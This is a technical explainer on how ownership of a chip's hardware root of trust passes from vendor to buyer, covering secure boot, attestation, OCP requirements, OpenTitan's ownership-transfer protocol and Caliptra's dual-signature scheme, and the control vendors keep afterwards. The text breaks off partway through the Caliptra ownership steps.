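# Transferring ownership of a hardware root of trust from chip vendor to buyer, and the control the vendor keeps

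## What it means to own a root of trust

A chip's root of trust is the hardware and first code that every later check of the chip's firmware or identity depends on. Firmware is the low-level software that starts a device and operates its hardware, usually with full access to memory, processors, voltage and fans. The root of trust controls which firmware the chip runs and lets the chip prove to other machines which chip it is and what it is running.

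The vendor, the firm that designs and provisions the chip, normally sets up the root of trust with its own keys. Some designs let a buyer install keys in place of the vendor's, or alongside them, so that the device accepts the buyer's commands. Engineers call this a transfer of ownership. The vendor may still keep some power over the device after the transfer, and that power is its residual control.

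*Ownership and Control of Firmware in Open Compute Project Devices* (Palmer, Visegrady and Osborne, 2018), a tutorial from IBM Research, begins with a data centre that buys a thousand identical devices, updates their firmware for years and finally sends them to a reclamation company. Suppose the devices are network adapters, the cards that connect servers to a network. Each card has a controller chip with its own firmware and its own root of trust, one of many in the server. The Open Compute Project is an industry body that Facebook, Intel and Rackspace founded in 2011 to share data-centre hardware designs. In the architecture in its *Platform Security Overview* (2021), network cards, drives and the main processor each have a root of trust, and a central one collects reports from the rest. Owning a server therefore means owning its chips one at a time, and the adapter's controller is enough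 to show how that works.

### How the chip decides what to run

The chip relies on digital signatures. A signer has two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it can give to anyone. It uses the private key to compute a signature over a file. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature came from that private key and that nobody has altered the file since. To do this check, the chip needs only a public key that an attacker cannot replace, which is why Palmer and colleagues want the stored key protected against writing but not against reading.

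Two parts of the chip provide that protection. The boot ROM is the first code the chip runs, fixed in the silicon and unchangeable after manufacture. Fuses are one-time programmable memory bits, which a programmer can set but nobody can reset. The Open Compute Project's *Hardware Secure Boot* specification describes how the two work together:

1. During provisioning, the vendor or another authorised party burns into the fuses a hash of the firmware signer's public key. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and any change to the data changes it.
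2. At power-on, the boot ROM copies the full public key and the first piece of changeable firmware, the bootloader, from flash storage into the chip's internal memory. Copying first prevents an attacker from swapping the files between the check and their use.
3. The boot ROM hashes the key it has just copied and compares the result with the fuses.
4. If the two match, the boot ROM uses the key to verify the bootloader's signature, and runs the bootloader only if the signature is valid. If they do not match, it tries the next place from which the device can boot.

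The bootloader then checks the next piece of firmware in the same way. This start-up process, in which each stage checks the next stage's signature before running it, is called secure boot.

The root key in the fuses usually signs a list of other keys, which in turn sign the firmware. The Open Compute Project recommends this because the root private key can then stay offline except when the list changes. The root key's owner can also use the list to delegate firmware signing. For example, a data-centre operator could own the adapter's root key and put the vendor's firmware-signing key on the list, so a vendor signature on the current firmware is not enough alone to establish who owns the root key.

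### How the chip proves what it is

Secure boot stops unauthorized firmware from running, but it doesn't let an outsider check what the device is running. That requires attestation, in which the device signs a statement about its identity, firmware and configuration.

The Open Compute Project's *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023) traces such statements back to a device secret, a random value unique to one chip. The chip derives a pair of identity keys from this secret. The party that provisions the chip, typically the vendor, then signs an identity certificate stating that the public key belongs to a genuine chip. The chip also produces a second key pair for everyday attestation and certifies it with the first. To check whether the adapter is sound, the server sends it a challenge. The adapter returns its certificates and a signed set of measurements, mostly hashes of its firmware.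 The server follows the certificates back to the provisioner's root key, checks the signature, and may compare the measurements with a list of known good values before it admits the adapter.

A chip can generate its device secret internally, or the factory can generate the secret outside the chip and inject it. Factories often prefer injection because external equipment produces random numbers faster and can test them more thoroughly. However, an injected secret has existed outside the chip, where somebody could have kept a copy. The Open Compute Project recommends that each chip generate its own secret and requires the provisioner to report which method it used.

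Attestation also depends on a lowest layer that is not itself measured. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's general model of attestation by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the example of a device whose boot ROM measures the bootloader, which in turn measures the operating system's kernel. Nothing below the boot ROM measures it, so claims about it have to come from an outside party, called an endorser. For the adapter, the natural endorser is the vendor. The paper also distinguishes trustworthiness, a quality of a system, from trust, a choice somebody makes about it. A buyer who cannot inspect the boot ROM has only the vendor's word to go on when making that choice.

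### Who counts as the owner

Palmer and colleagues define the owner as the party that controls what firmware may run on a device. The owner need not have bought the device, possess it or hold the intellectual property in the firmware. By this definition, the vendor owns the thousand adapters when they leave the factory, because its key determines which firmware they run. If nothing changes on delivery, the vendor still owns them after the operator has paid for them and installed them in its racks.

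Other sources use "owner" differently. The Open Compute Project's specification for device ownership transfer, written by Hillier and Zhang, engineers at the chip vendor Nvidia, calls the purchaser the device owner. The Open Compute Project's *OCP OSF Checklist (v1.1)*, a set of requirements for open firmware on a server's main processors, uses the term for whoever owns the physical machine. Under both definitions, the owner is the party that ought to gain control. Only the IBM definition, under which the owner is the party that has control, allows for a buyer who is not the owner.

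Deciding what runs is still only part of what a party can do to a chip. Four powers are worth keeping apart:

1. Authorising code: holding the private key, or one of the keys, without whose signature the device will not run firmware.
2. Knowing secrets: having a copy of the device secret, or of anything else from which the chip derives its keys.
3. Vouching for identity: running the certificate authority whose signature convinces others that a chip is genuine.
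4. Taking ownership back: being able to remove the present owner's keys, with or without consent.

One party can have some of these without the rest. In the Open Compute Project's attestation design, an operator that takes over an adapter installs its own key for approving updates, may order a new attestation key, and may issue its own certificate over the chip's identity. The operator can then authorise code, but the underlying identity is still the one the vendor created. The project advises against changing the device secret and identity keys in the field and reserves any change to the provisioner, to preserve proof of where the chip came from. An operator may also replace the vendor's certificates with its own, for instance because the chip lacks room for both, but the chip then has to go back to the provisioner to be returned securely to its factory state.

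### Where the first key comes from

A device can check a new command against its owner's key only after it has an owner. It has no key to check the first command against, so whoever takes control of the device first may keep that control. Palmer and colleagues describe three common ways to handle this problem.

A device imprinted in the field takes as its owner the first party to send it a key. *The Resurrecting Duckling*, a 1999 paper by Stajano and Anderson on small wireless devices, borrows the term from ducklings, which follow the first moving thing they see that makes a sound after they hatch. In the paper's scheme, the device keeps its owner until a "death" that wipes its memory and readies it for another. Security engineers call the principle trust on first use, meaning that the device, or the person using it, accepts the first key without proof and checks later ones against it. A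 designer can allow further imprinting after a wipe, or permanently prevent it by blowing a fuse. The device is vulnerable before its first use, because a thief who diverts a shipment of genuine adapters can imprint them and pass them on. The buyer will then receive authentic hardware that somebody else controls.

Temporary transport keys protect devices on their way from the manufacturer to the next organisation in the chain. The manufacturer loads one secret key into a whole batch and shares it only with that organisation, which uses it to take control of the devices. This method suits cheap devices with little computing power, but it works only when the organisations are few and the manufacturer knows at production time who will buy the devices.

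A device given permanent keys at manufacture generates its first key pair in a secure factory, and the manufacturer signs a certificate for it. Trusted Platform Modules, the security chips in many computers, are set up this way, and so is IBM's 4767 cryptographic coprocessor, which receives its keys after the factory has sealed it inside an enclosure that reacts to tampering. Palmer and colleagues prefer this method where security matters most, because the device can identify and protect itself before it leaves the factory. This method also gives the manufacturer the most lasting role, because the chip's identity depends on the manufacturer's certificate from then on.

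Vendors can combine the methods so that the buyer owns part of the device. In one combination that Palmer and colleagues mention, permanent factory keys control one portion of the firmware, and the buyer imprints secondary keys in the field to control the rest.

Opinion divides on whether a new owner should need anyone's permission. Hillier and Zhang chose trust on first use for their scheme because they found explicit authorisation, from vendor to first buyer and from each buyer to the next, too burdensome across large fleets. They concede that this raises the risk of a bad actor claiming the device first, and rely on attestation and recovery to contain it. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* documentation, for an open-source root-of-trust chip, instead requires either the vendor or the current owner to endorse the next owner's keys. Endorsement stops a thief in the supply chain from taking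 ownership, but it also gives the endorser a say over who may own the device next, and on first sale the endorser is the vendor. This suits a buyer worried mainly about theft, but one worried about the vendor may well prefer trust on first use, provided it installs its key quickly, ideally as soon as the chip has an identity, as the Open Compute Project advises.

### A handover between two parties that distrust each other

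After the first key come the later ones, and for these Palmer and colleagues offer a model small enough for a cheap chip. The device stores four things:

- the current owner, as a public-key certificate or some unambiguous reference to one;
- the previous owner, in the same form;
- a designated successor, if the owner has named one, in which case the device refuses to pass to anybody else;
- a reversibility flag, which records whether the previous owner may take the device back.

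To transfer ownership, the current owner signs a command and the device checks the signature against the key on record. In *Managing transfer of device ownership*, a patent on the method by Osborne, Palmer and Visegrady (2018), the device then records the current owner as the previous owner and the new owner as the current one. It also updates the successor and the flag if the command includes them. The record takes up less than six kilobytes, even with full certificates.

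In Palmer and colleagues' worked example, a fictional country, the Republic of Utopia (UTO), is giving a device to another, the People's Republic of Utopia (PRU), and neither trusts the other. Both know a third key, the service key. The table shows the main stages, with their original labels.

| Stage | Current owner | Previous owner | May the previous owner take it back? | Who effectively controls the device |
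| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C2 | UTO | UTO, older key | Does not matter | UTO |
| C4/S5 | PRU | UTO | Yes | UTO and PRU |
| S1 | PRU | UTO | No | PRU, which has yet to acknowledge the handover |
| S2 | PRU, newer key | PRU, older key | Does not matter | PRU |
| S4 | PRU | Erased | No | PRU |
| C3 | Service key | UTO | Yes | Both; UTO can reclaim it without the service key |
| U1 | Service key, with PRU as successor | UTO | No | Both know the key, but only PRU can own the device next |
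| U2 | Service key | UTO | No | Anyone with the service key, UTO included |

The simplest route runs from C2 through S1 and S2 to S4. UTO signs the device over with no right of return. PRU accepts by replacing its first key with a second key of its own. This shifts the entries in the record, so PRU's old key takes the previous owner's place and UTO drops out. PRU can then erase the history.

A cautious UTO would rather transfer the device through C4/S5. In this condition the device lists PRU as its owner, but the flag still lets UTO recall it, even though PRU might reasonably think the transfer is complete. Palmer and colleagues give the condition two labels, one for each side, because both certificates effectively control the device. PRU has sole control only when the flag no longer permits a return.

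The service key is for handovers in which the two sides never deal with each other directly. UTO can put the device under the shared key, and PRU can claim it later with a transition certificate prepared offline. At U1 this is fairly safe, because the device will accept only PRU as its next owner. At U2 no next owner is named, so anyone who knows the service key can take the device. That includes UTO, even though it has formally given up its right of return. Palmer and colleagues admit that the missing right of return is "only a policy restriction" at that point. They also mark the stages under a service key, and the irrevocable transfers, as events to audit.

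If a chip vendor takes UTO's place and the data-centre operator takes PRU's, the model gives a clear test of a clean sale. The vendor's key should be in neither owner's entry, the flag should be off, and no shared key should open the device. The model leaves out who builds the state machine, in hardware or firmware, that reads the four entries and enforces them. A transfer changes the entries without changing who designed the circuit or wrote the code that enforces them.

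### What the Open Compute Project asks of vendors

The Open Compute Project's secure boot specification has the broadest requirement, that secure boot "shall permit complete transfer of ownership or control of the device", for example by invalidating the supplier's keys with the customer's. Under the specification, manufacturers may not keep master unlock keys, backdoor keys or recovery keys. Stajano and Anderson described a use for such a key in 1999. If the rightful user lost the secret, a manufacturer with a master password could order the device to wipe itself. Hillier and Zhang provide for a similar vendor override, a command signed by the vendor that removes an owner's keys without the owner's consent, which is hard to reconcile with the ban on recovery keys.

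The specification has its own exception, for devices that require both the manufacturer's and the customer's signatures on their firmware. On these devices, the manufacturer may keep its keys. They become secondary to the customer's, but the device must enforce both signatures equally, and neither may override the other. This benefits the adapter's buyer, since the vendor can no longer install firmware that the buyer has not approved. The transfer is still well short of complete, because the buyer can refuse any firmware but cannot run its own without the vendor's agreement. By the IBM definition, the two are joint owners.

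The project's open firmware checklist of October 2020 sets more detailed requirements for the firmware of a server's main processors. Owners must be able either to choose their own signing key and change it over time, or to obtain the existing keys through a transfer. A machine does not comply if its buyer has to choose permanent keys in advance and give them to the chipset vendor. It must be possible to transfer ownership at least eight times, and to a party that nobody named beforehand. The minimum was set at eight because of the limits of chipsets at the time. According to the checklist, users thought this was too low, and the ideal would be no limit, as in Chromebooks. These requirements don't cover the network adapter, because the checklist excludes device firmware.

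The project's newest baseline requires less. In January 2026 the project published S.O.L.I.D., a set of security requirements for each type of device. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, it gives vendors concrete targets that the project's earlier audit scheme lacked. The baseline's text, *Requirements* (Hummel, 2026), requires the vendor to sign all production firmware except the first, immutable stage. Support for a second signature by the customer is only "preferable". *Requirements* refers readers to the older secure boot specification for details, so the demand for complete transfer has not disappeared, but a vendor could meet the 2026 signing rule with a device that accepts no key from its buyer.

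### Four questions to ask of each power

Vendors can thus meet the description "complete transfer" to very different degrees. A fair judgement requires asking the same four questions about each power the vendor keeps: what the vendor holds (such as a signing key, a copy of a secret, a certificate authority, or a design that nobody else can change), what access it needs to use the power, whether the owner would notice, and whether the owner can remove the power. Access matters because a power that works only with the chip on a repair bench is a smaller worry than one that works through a routine update.

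The answers can differ for a single power, such as the one UTO has at stage C4/S5. UTO holds a private key that matches the previous owner's entry, but to use it, UTO must get a signed command to the device, which may be difficult if PRU keeps the device on a closed network. PRU would notice if it regularly checked the ownership record, and would otherwise find out when the device began to refuse its commands. The power can also be removed, since it ends when the device reaches S1. By contrast, attestation cannot independently reveal what the network adapter's boot ROM does, because no lower layer measures it, and no owner can replace the ROM.

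## How OpenTitan passes from one owner to the next

The OpenTitan project publishes the hardware design of its open-source root-of-trust chip, the rules for transferring ownership and the code that applies them, so outsiders can follow each step of a transfer and see whose signature it needs.

Google launched OpenTitan in 2018 with lowRISC, a not-for-profit company in Cambridge, England, that now runs the project. The main design, Earl Grey, is a stand-alone chip. According to OpenTitan's timeline, the chipmaker Nuvoton began producing it in February 2025, and the chip first shipped in Chromebooks in March 2026. Google said in *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) that it expected to deploy the chip in its data centres later that year. Another design, Darjeeling, is a block for use in a larger chip, and Rivos has announced that its production server chips contain it.

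OpenTitan chips are "not open-market parts", according to *OpenTitan*, lowRISC's page for prospective users, so a buyer cannot simply order one. The design is free, but a company that wants to manufacture it also needs proprietary components from chipmakers and foundries, including memories and the circuits that generate random numbers. Supply may widen, since the chipmaker Realtek joined the project in June 2026 to develop its own OpenTitan chips (lowRISC, *Realtek joins OpenTitan coalition to develop discrete hardware root of trust devices*, 2026). For now, most people will get an OpenTitan chip inside a finished product, and whether they can become the chip's owner depends on how the product's maker set it up. Google's announcement mentions no procedure for Chromebook buyers to install their own keys.

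### Who signs each boot stage

OpenTitan calls the vendor the Silicon Creator and the owner the Silicon Owner. The Silicon Creator is the party whose public keys the factory puts into the chip. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* divides the start-up process between the two:

| Stage | What it does | Who signs it | Who can change it after manufacture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROM | Checks and starts ROM_EXT | Nobody, since it is part of the silicon | Nobody |
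| ROM_EXT, the ROM extension | Checks the bootloader and carries out ownership commands | Vendor | Vendor |
| BL0, the bootloader | Starts the owner's software | Owner | Owner |
| Kernel | Runs the owner's applications | Owner | Owner |

This division protects a buyer from earlier owners. No owner can change the ROM or ROM_EXT, so a previous owner cannot leave altered code there for the next one. The new owner has to trust only the vendor, but every owner of a chip has to trust the same vendor because the chip's Silicon Creator cannot change.

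The Silicon Creator can be a company other than the chip's maker. The keys that check ROM_EXT sit in one-time programmable memory, and the factory can write a different set for each product line. OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* gives one reason for doing so, which is to let some owners "act as effective Silicon Creators". A customer with its own product line could have its own keys written at the factory and sign ROM_EXT as well as the later stages. The factory then locks that memory, so later owners cannot become Silicon Creators through a transfer.

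### The owner's four kinds of key

The chip records its owner in an owner block, a 2,048-byte file in flash memory that contains the owner's public keys and settings. In OpenTitan's current draft of the transfer protocol, an owner has four kinds of key:

- The owner key signs the owner block, and so vouches for all the other keys in it.
- The unlock key signs the command that opens the chip to a new owner block.
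- The activate key signs the command that brings a new owner block into force.
- Application keys sign the firmware. An owner can have several, for example one for production and another for testing.

One key could do all four jobs, but separate keys let an owner protect each one according to how powerful it is and how often the owner needs it. The draft suggests keeping the owner key offline in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing keys, and requiring several people to approve its use. The activate key can stay on an online system. A thief who steals an application key can sign firmware that the chip will run, but cannot transfer ownership of the chip.

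The owner key also works in place of the activate and unlock keys. According to OpenTitan's reference code (*ownership_key.h*), the chip tries the owner key if a signature doesn't match either of them. An owner that loses its unlock key can therefore still unlock its chips with the owner key.

### Ownership states and update modes

The chip is always in one of five ownership states, which determine what owner blocks it will accept:

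| State | What the chip accepts |
| --- | --- |
| LockedOwner | No new owner |
| UnlockedSelf | A new block from the present owner |
| UnlockedAny | A block from any new owner |
| UnlockedEndorsed | A block from the one new owner whose key the present owner has named |
| Recovery | No block, until the vendor intervenes |

A chip has an owner in every state, including the three unlocked ones, except Recovery, which the draft calls a "nearly-fatal error state".

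The unlock key is dangerous in the wrong hands because it can open the chip to a stranger. An owner can limit its power by choosing an update mode, which is one of the settings in the owner block:

| Update mode | What the unlock key can do | Can the owner install a new block without unlocking? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open | Put the chip in any unlocked state | No |
| Self | Put the chip in UnlockedSelf only | No |
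| NewVersion | Nothing | Yes, if the block has a higher version number |
| SelfVersion | Put the chip in UnlockedSelf only | Yes, if the block has a higher version number |

NewVersion and SelfVersion also save work in a large fleet. Each unlock or activate command applies to a single chip, so an operator with a thousand network adapters would need two thousand signed commands to change one setting on all of them. With either mode, the operator can sign one new block and send it to every adapter.

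In every mode except Open, someone who steals the unlock key cannot change who owns the chip, and the legitimate owner cannot transfer it directly either. Before a sale, the owner has to install a new block, signed with the owner key, that sets the mode back to Open.

### An endorsed transfer, command by command

Suppose a data-centre operator is selling a server to a known buyer, and the server's OpenTitan chip is in the LockedOwner state and Open mode. The chip's flash memory has two halves, A and B, and the seller's firmware runs from A. Two other areas of flash, page 0 and page 1, hold identical copies of the seller's owner block.

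ROM_EXT carries out ownership commands only while the chip is starting. To send one, the firmware leaves the command in a reserved piece of memory and restarts the chip. The transfer then goes as follows:

1. The buyer sends the seller its public owner key. The seller prepares an unlock command that contains this key, the mode UnlockedEndorsed, part of the chip's identification number and the chip's current nonce. A nonce is a number for one use only, in this case a random 64-bit integer that the chip stores. The seller signs the command with its unlock key and restarts the chip.
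2. ROM_EXT checks the signature, the nonce and the identification number. If all are correct, it saves a hash of the buyer's key, changes the state to UnlockedEndorsed and generates a new nonce. If any is wrong, it returns an error and the chip stays locked.
3. The seller delivers the server. The buyer writes its own owner block to page 1, signed with its owner key, and restarts the chip. ROM_EXT accepts the block only if it is valid and comes from the buyer whom the seller named. Otherwise the seller's block on page 0 remains in force, and the buyer can try again.
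4. The buyer loads its firmware into half B, signed with one of its application keys, and asks the chip to start from there. If ROM_EXT finds no valid firmware in B, it starts the seller's firmware in A under the seller's settings. The buyer can then correct its block or its firmware.
5. Once its own firmware runs, the buyer signs an activate command with its activate key. The command includes the current nonce, the chip's identification number and a choice of which half to start from in future.
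6. ROM_EXT copies the buyer's block from page 1 to page 0, returns the chip to LockedOwner and generates another nonce. The buyer is now the owner.

The nonce and identification number stop anyone from reusing a signed command. If the operator later bought the same server back and put its old keys on the chip, someone who had kept a copy of the original unlock command could not use it, because the nonce would have changed. The command would also fail on a different chip, because the identification number would not match.

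In the draft's procedure, the trial start in step 4 lets the buyer find a mistake in the new block while the seller's block and firmware are still there to fall back on. If the chip adopted the new block immediately, a buyer who had put the wrong application key in it could be left with a chip that would not run any of the buyer's firmware.

This fallback also lets the seller keep some control until activation. According to the comments in OpenTitan's *ownership.c*, ROM_EXT loads the application keys from both pages while the chip is unlocked, so it can run the seller's or the buyer's firmware. The seller can also cancel the transfer by signing an abort command with its unlock key, if it knows the current nonce and can get the command to the chip. This resembles stage C4/S5 in the model by Palmer and colleagues, where UTO and PRU both effectively control the device. A buyer should therefore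 activate its block before putting anything sensitive on the chip.

A buyer may also hesitate to install its keys through the seller's firmware, which is still running when the server arrives. The buyer can instead use ROM_EXT's rescue mode, which takes data over a cable. According to OpenTitan's *ROM_EXT Rescue Protocol*, the chip accepts an owner block this way only if the block is valid and a transfer is under way. The current owner decides which rescue commands work, so the buyer should ask the seller to leave the command for sending an owner block enabled.

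The seller's data may stay on the chip after the transfer. The draft lists erasing the previous owner's half of the flash among the effects of activation, but marks the command's erase option "currently unimplemented". The seller should wipe its secrets before unlocking the chip, as the project's earlier specification instructs.

Outside a transfer, if one of the two pages is damaged, ROM_EXT restores it from the other. The chip enters Recovery only if both are damaged. ROM_EXT also makes page 0 read-only before it starts the owner's firmware, so an attacker who takes over that firmware cannot rewrite the current owner block.

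### When the seller doesn't name a buyer

In an unlocked transfer, the seller sets the mode to UnlockedAny and leaves out the next owner's key. The later steps are the same, except that ROM_EXT has no saved hash to compare with the new owner's key. This suits the reclamation company in Palmer and colleagues' example, which may receive a thousand devices without knowing who will buy them.

The drawback, as usual with trust on first use, is that a thief who reaches the chip before the buyer does can install and activate their own block. The seller can send a command to abort the transfer, but only before the thief activates the block. An endorsed transfer prevents this takeover, provided the seller knows the buyer's key before shipping the chip.

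An owner can also follow the same steps to revise its own block without selling the chip. It puts the chip in UnlockedSelf, writes the revised block to page 1, tests it with firmware in the spare half and activates it. The owner signs every command itself, and the new block must come from the same owner.

### How a seal ties the block to one chip

By itself, a valid signature on an owner block shows only that the holder of the signing key approved the block's contents, not that the signer owns the chip. ROM_EXT checks the signature with a public key contained in the block itself, so anyone can generate a key pair, put the public key in a block and sign the block with the private key.

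The chip therefore adds a seal to the block. It computes this 256-bit code from the block and a secret key, using KMAC, a hash that only somebody with the key can compute. The key comes from the chip's own key manager, the hardware that derives and guards its secrets. At each start, ROM_EXT computes the seal again and compares it with the one in the block. If an attacker copies a sealed block to another chip, the seal will not match, because that chip has a different secret.

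In the LockedOwner state, the reference code normally lets only a sealed block determine who owns the chip. If the owner has chosen NewVersion or SelfVersion, the code also accepts a signed block without a seal, provided it contains the same owner key as the sealed block and a higher version number. The chip seals the new block on acceptance. If an attacker wrote a self-signed block to page 1, the block would fail this test, and ROM_EXT would replace it with a copy of page 0.

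Because the chip adds the seal, an owner can sign one block and install it across a fleet. The owner can also restrict a block to a particular chip or group of chips by specifying all or part of the identification number. ROM_EXT fills in the chip's actual number before it checks the signature, so the check fails on any chip that doesn't match.

### From the vendor's endorsement to the owner's

The rule that either the vendor or the current owner must endorse the next owner's keys comes from OpenTitan's earlier specification, which has only two ownership states, locked and unlocked. The current owner unlocks the chip with a signed command, and an endorser then signs the new owner's public keys. ROM_EXT checks this endorsement against a key from the previous owner or the vendor.

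The vendor's endorsement was meant for cases such as resale. An owner could unlock a chip and return it to the vendor, which could later endorse a buyer without involving the old owner again. Under the specification, the vendor could not unlock a locked chip, so it could choose the next owner only after the current owner had unlocked it.

The endorser could also attach lasting conditions to an endorsement, such as limiting the new keys to a single device or requiring certain fuse settings before the chip would accept them. If a chip implemented these conditions, a later transfer could not remove them.

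The earlier specification also allows a fixed owner, an option already present in OpenTitan's version 0.1 of the specification, by Miguel Osorio. The factory installs one owner for a whole product line and disables transfer, and the owner's bootloader keys go into ROM_EXT itself. A second-hand buyer has no command for taking ownership of the device. The fixed owner also depends more on the vendor, because any change to the bootloader keys requires a new ROM_EXT signed by the vendor. The vendor can therefore end the owner's control by changing those keys.

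The current draft no longer lists the vendor's endorsement or the fixed owner among its transfer procedures. Its stated aim is to let owners transfer chips "without assistance (or interference) from the manufacturer". An owner can still prevent a chip's transfer by choosing a restrictive update mode, but can later reverse that choice with its owner key.

### Whether the vendor can still help or interfere

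An ordinary resale meets the first half of this aim. The seller signs the unlock command, and the buyer signs the owner block, the firmware and the activate command. The vendor signs nothing, so the sale could go ahead even if the vendor had gone out of business.

The first sale may differ from later ones. In the current draft, a working chip always has an owner, so it must leave the factory with somebody's keys on it. If they are the vendor's, the first buyer needs the vendor to unlock the chip. The factory can avoid this by installing the buyer's keys or shipping the chip already unlocked. The vendor's help is also necessary if a chip enters Recovery.

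The second half of the aim, freedom from interference, is harder to reconcile with the project's own code. The vendor has a recovery key, described in *ownership_key.h* as a way to rescue chips that have no valid owner. But in OpenTitan's *ownership_unlock.c*, ROM_EXT also accepts this key on a locked chip that has a valid owner, if the chip is in Open mode. The vendor can therefore override the owner by signing an unlock command for UnlockedAny or UnlockedEndorsed, after which a new owner can take the chip. In a comment beside the check, a programmer asks for a way to control whether the recovery key works there, so the project may intend to change the code. In this respect the newer code gives the vendor more power than the earlier specification, which ruled out unlocking by the vendor.

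The vendor would still need access to the chip. Its command must include the current nonce and the chip's identification number, and must reach ROM_EXT through the owner's firmware or the rescue mode. The owner's settings can block unlock commands in rescue mode. If the vendor did unlock the chip, an owner monitoring the ownership state would see the change and could abort the transfer before anyone activated a new block.

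A simpler protection is to choose any update mode except Open. The code then rejects every attempt to unlock the chip for a new owner before checking the signature, so neither the vendor's recovery key nor a stolen unlock key will work. The draft presents these modes only as a defence against leaked unlock keys, but for a buyer worried about the vendor, blocking the recovery key may be the best reason to use them.

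The protection depends on ROM_EXT, which the vendor signs. The reference code includes a function, *sku_creator_owner_init*, through which a vendor's version of ROM_EXT can install or update an owner's configuration whenever the chip starts. The function does nothing by default, and according to the code comments it is a temporary measure for existing chips and development. But a vendor that builds its own ROM_EXT could use it, so a buyer needs to know which code its chip runs as well as what the protocol specifies.

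According to Google's announcement, ownership transfer "helps to move away from co-signing", in which vendor and owner must both sign the same firmware, and gives owners full control of their update schedule. OpenTitan removes the co-signing requirement from the bootloader onwards, so an owner can write, sign and release its own firmware at any time. Because the ROM_EXT code is open, an owner that finds a fault in it can publish a correction, but its chip will not run the corrected version until the vendor signs it.

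## How Caliptra binds an owner's key to a chip

Caliptra, like OpenTitan, is an open-source root of trust. Chipmakers build it as a block into a larger data-centre chip, such as a processor, drive controller or network adapter, whereas OpenTitan's main design is a separate chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project and first published its specifications through the Open Compute Project. Microsoft promised in *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security* to open the hardware design and firmware as well. CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation consortium for open hardware, announced in December 2022 that Caliptra had joined it.

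Anyone may use the design or contribute to it, but a committee of the four founding companies settles major technical questions and licenses the trademark, according to CHIPS Alliance's project presentation *Caliptra* (2025). Two of the founders, AMD and Nvidia, sell data-centre chips, and the other two, Google and Microsoft, buy them in large numbers, so both vendors and buyers helped write the rules.

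Caliptra 1.0, from February 2024, gave a chip an identity, measured its firmware and checked an owner's signature on Caliptra's own code. The chip's vendor still had to provide a way to check the rest of the firmware. Version 2.0, from April 2025, added an optional subsystem with a second microcontroller, which lets Caliptra verify the chip's other firmware. Caliptra's method of changing owners depends on this subsystem, and CHIPS Alliance (2025) lists ownership transfer among its features in version 2.1, released that October. lowRISC, the company that runs OpenTitan, has since helped develop tests for version 2.2, according to CHIPS Alliance (2026).

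Caliptra can give a chip an owner by burning a hash of the owner's key into the chip's fuses. This is permanent, so the chip would keep its first owner for life. CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer*, an article on reusing data-centre hardware, gives resale and repair as reasons to avoid permanent keys. Caliptra therefore also implements the Open Compute Project's Device Ownership Transfer specification, by the Nvidia engineers Hillier and Zhang. In Caliptra's version, the owner's keys can change, and the fuses record only how many times the chip has gone into and out of ownership.

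### Two signatures on the same firmware

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification for version 2.1, requires both the vendor and an owner to sign Caliptra's firmware. When the chip powers on, the boot ROM makes these checks:

1. It hashes the list of vendor keys that comes with the firmware and compares the result with the vendor's hash in the fuses. It also rejects any vendor key that the fuses mark as revoked.
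2. It hashes the owner's public keys, which also come with the firmware, and compares the result with the owner's hash, if the chip has one.
3. It checks the vendor's signature and the owner's. Both cover the same table of contents, which lists a hash for each part of the firmware.
4. It hashes each part and compares the result with the table. It also rejects the firmware if its security version number is lower than a counter in the fuses.

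Until someone installs the hash of an owner's key on the chip, the chip has nothing to compare in step 2, so anyone can make a key pair and supply the owner's signature.

Other devices combine the two parties' signatures differently. The table compares three possible rules:

| Whose signature the firmware needs | What the vendor can do alone | What the owner can do alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor and owner | Block any new firmware, but run none | Block any new firmware, but run none |
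| Vendor or owner | Run its own firmware, but not block the owner's | Run its own firmware, but not block the vendor's |
| Owner alone | Neither run nor block firmware | Run any firmware and block all other firmware |

Caliptra follows the vendor-and-owner rule once it has an owner's key. OpenTitan's bootloader and kernel follow the owner-alone rule.

Under Caliptra's rule, the owner can block firmware updates but cannot issue them alone, as on the jointly signed devices that the Open Compute Project's secure boot specification allows. A data-centre operator can refuse an update to a network adapter by withholding its signature, but it cannot run its own fix to Caliptra's open-source firmware until the vendor signs it too. If the vendor closes down, the adapter will still run firmware that both have signed, but it will never accept a new version.

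The owner may also be unable to return to older firmware after approving an update. CHIPS Alliance's *Integrator's Guide* describes a process, still in development, in which new firmware burns a fuse to revoke the vendor's previous key. The chip then rejects older firmware that relies on that key, even if the owner's signature on it is still valid. Raising the version counter also makes the chip reject older firmware. An owner should check an update for such changes before signing it.

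The vendor's signature also protects the owner. Someone who steals the operator's signing key still needs the vendor's signature to run malicious firmware on the adapters. If only the owner's signature were required, the stolen key would be enough.

Hillier and Zhang's specification covers only the owner's signature and lets each vendor decide whether to require its own. A device can therefore comply whether it requires both signatures or only the owner's. A buyer who wants to write firmware needs to ask which applies.

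### Two keys and four states

An owner has two key pairs. The chip uses the public code authentication key (CAK) to check the owner's signature on firmware. It uses the public lock authorization key (LAK) to check commands that lock, change or release ownership. The owner keeps both private keys. OpenTitan separates firmware signing from control of ownership in the same way.

The specification has four ownership states:

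| State | Owner's keys on the chip | Whose signature counts | After a loss of power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uninitialized | None | The vendor's | No change |
| Volatile | CAK, usually with a LAK, in temporary memory | The owner's, plus the vendor's if the device requires it | Returns to Uninitialized |
| Locked | CAK and LAK, in a stored record | The owner's, plus the vendor's if the device requires it | No change |
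| Disabled | LAK only, in a stored record | The vendor's | No change |

In Caliptra's version, the commands usually come from the baseboard management controller, a small computer that manages the server. An operator takes over a new adapter in three steps:

1. The management controller sends the CAK and LAK. The chip asks for no signature and checks only that it has no owner yet. It stores the keys in memory that survives a restart but not a loss of power.
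2. The chip restarts. Before any firmware loads, Caliptra receives a hash of the CAK, which can override an owner's hash in the fuses, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Reference ROM Specification*. The chip is now in the Volatile state and runs only firmware that the operator has signed.
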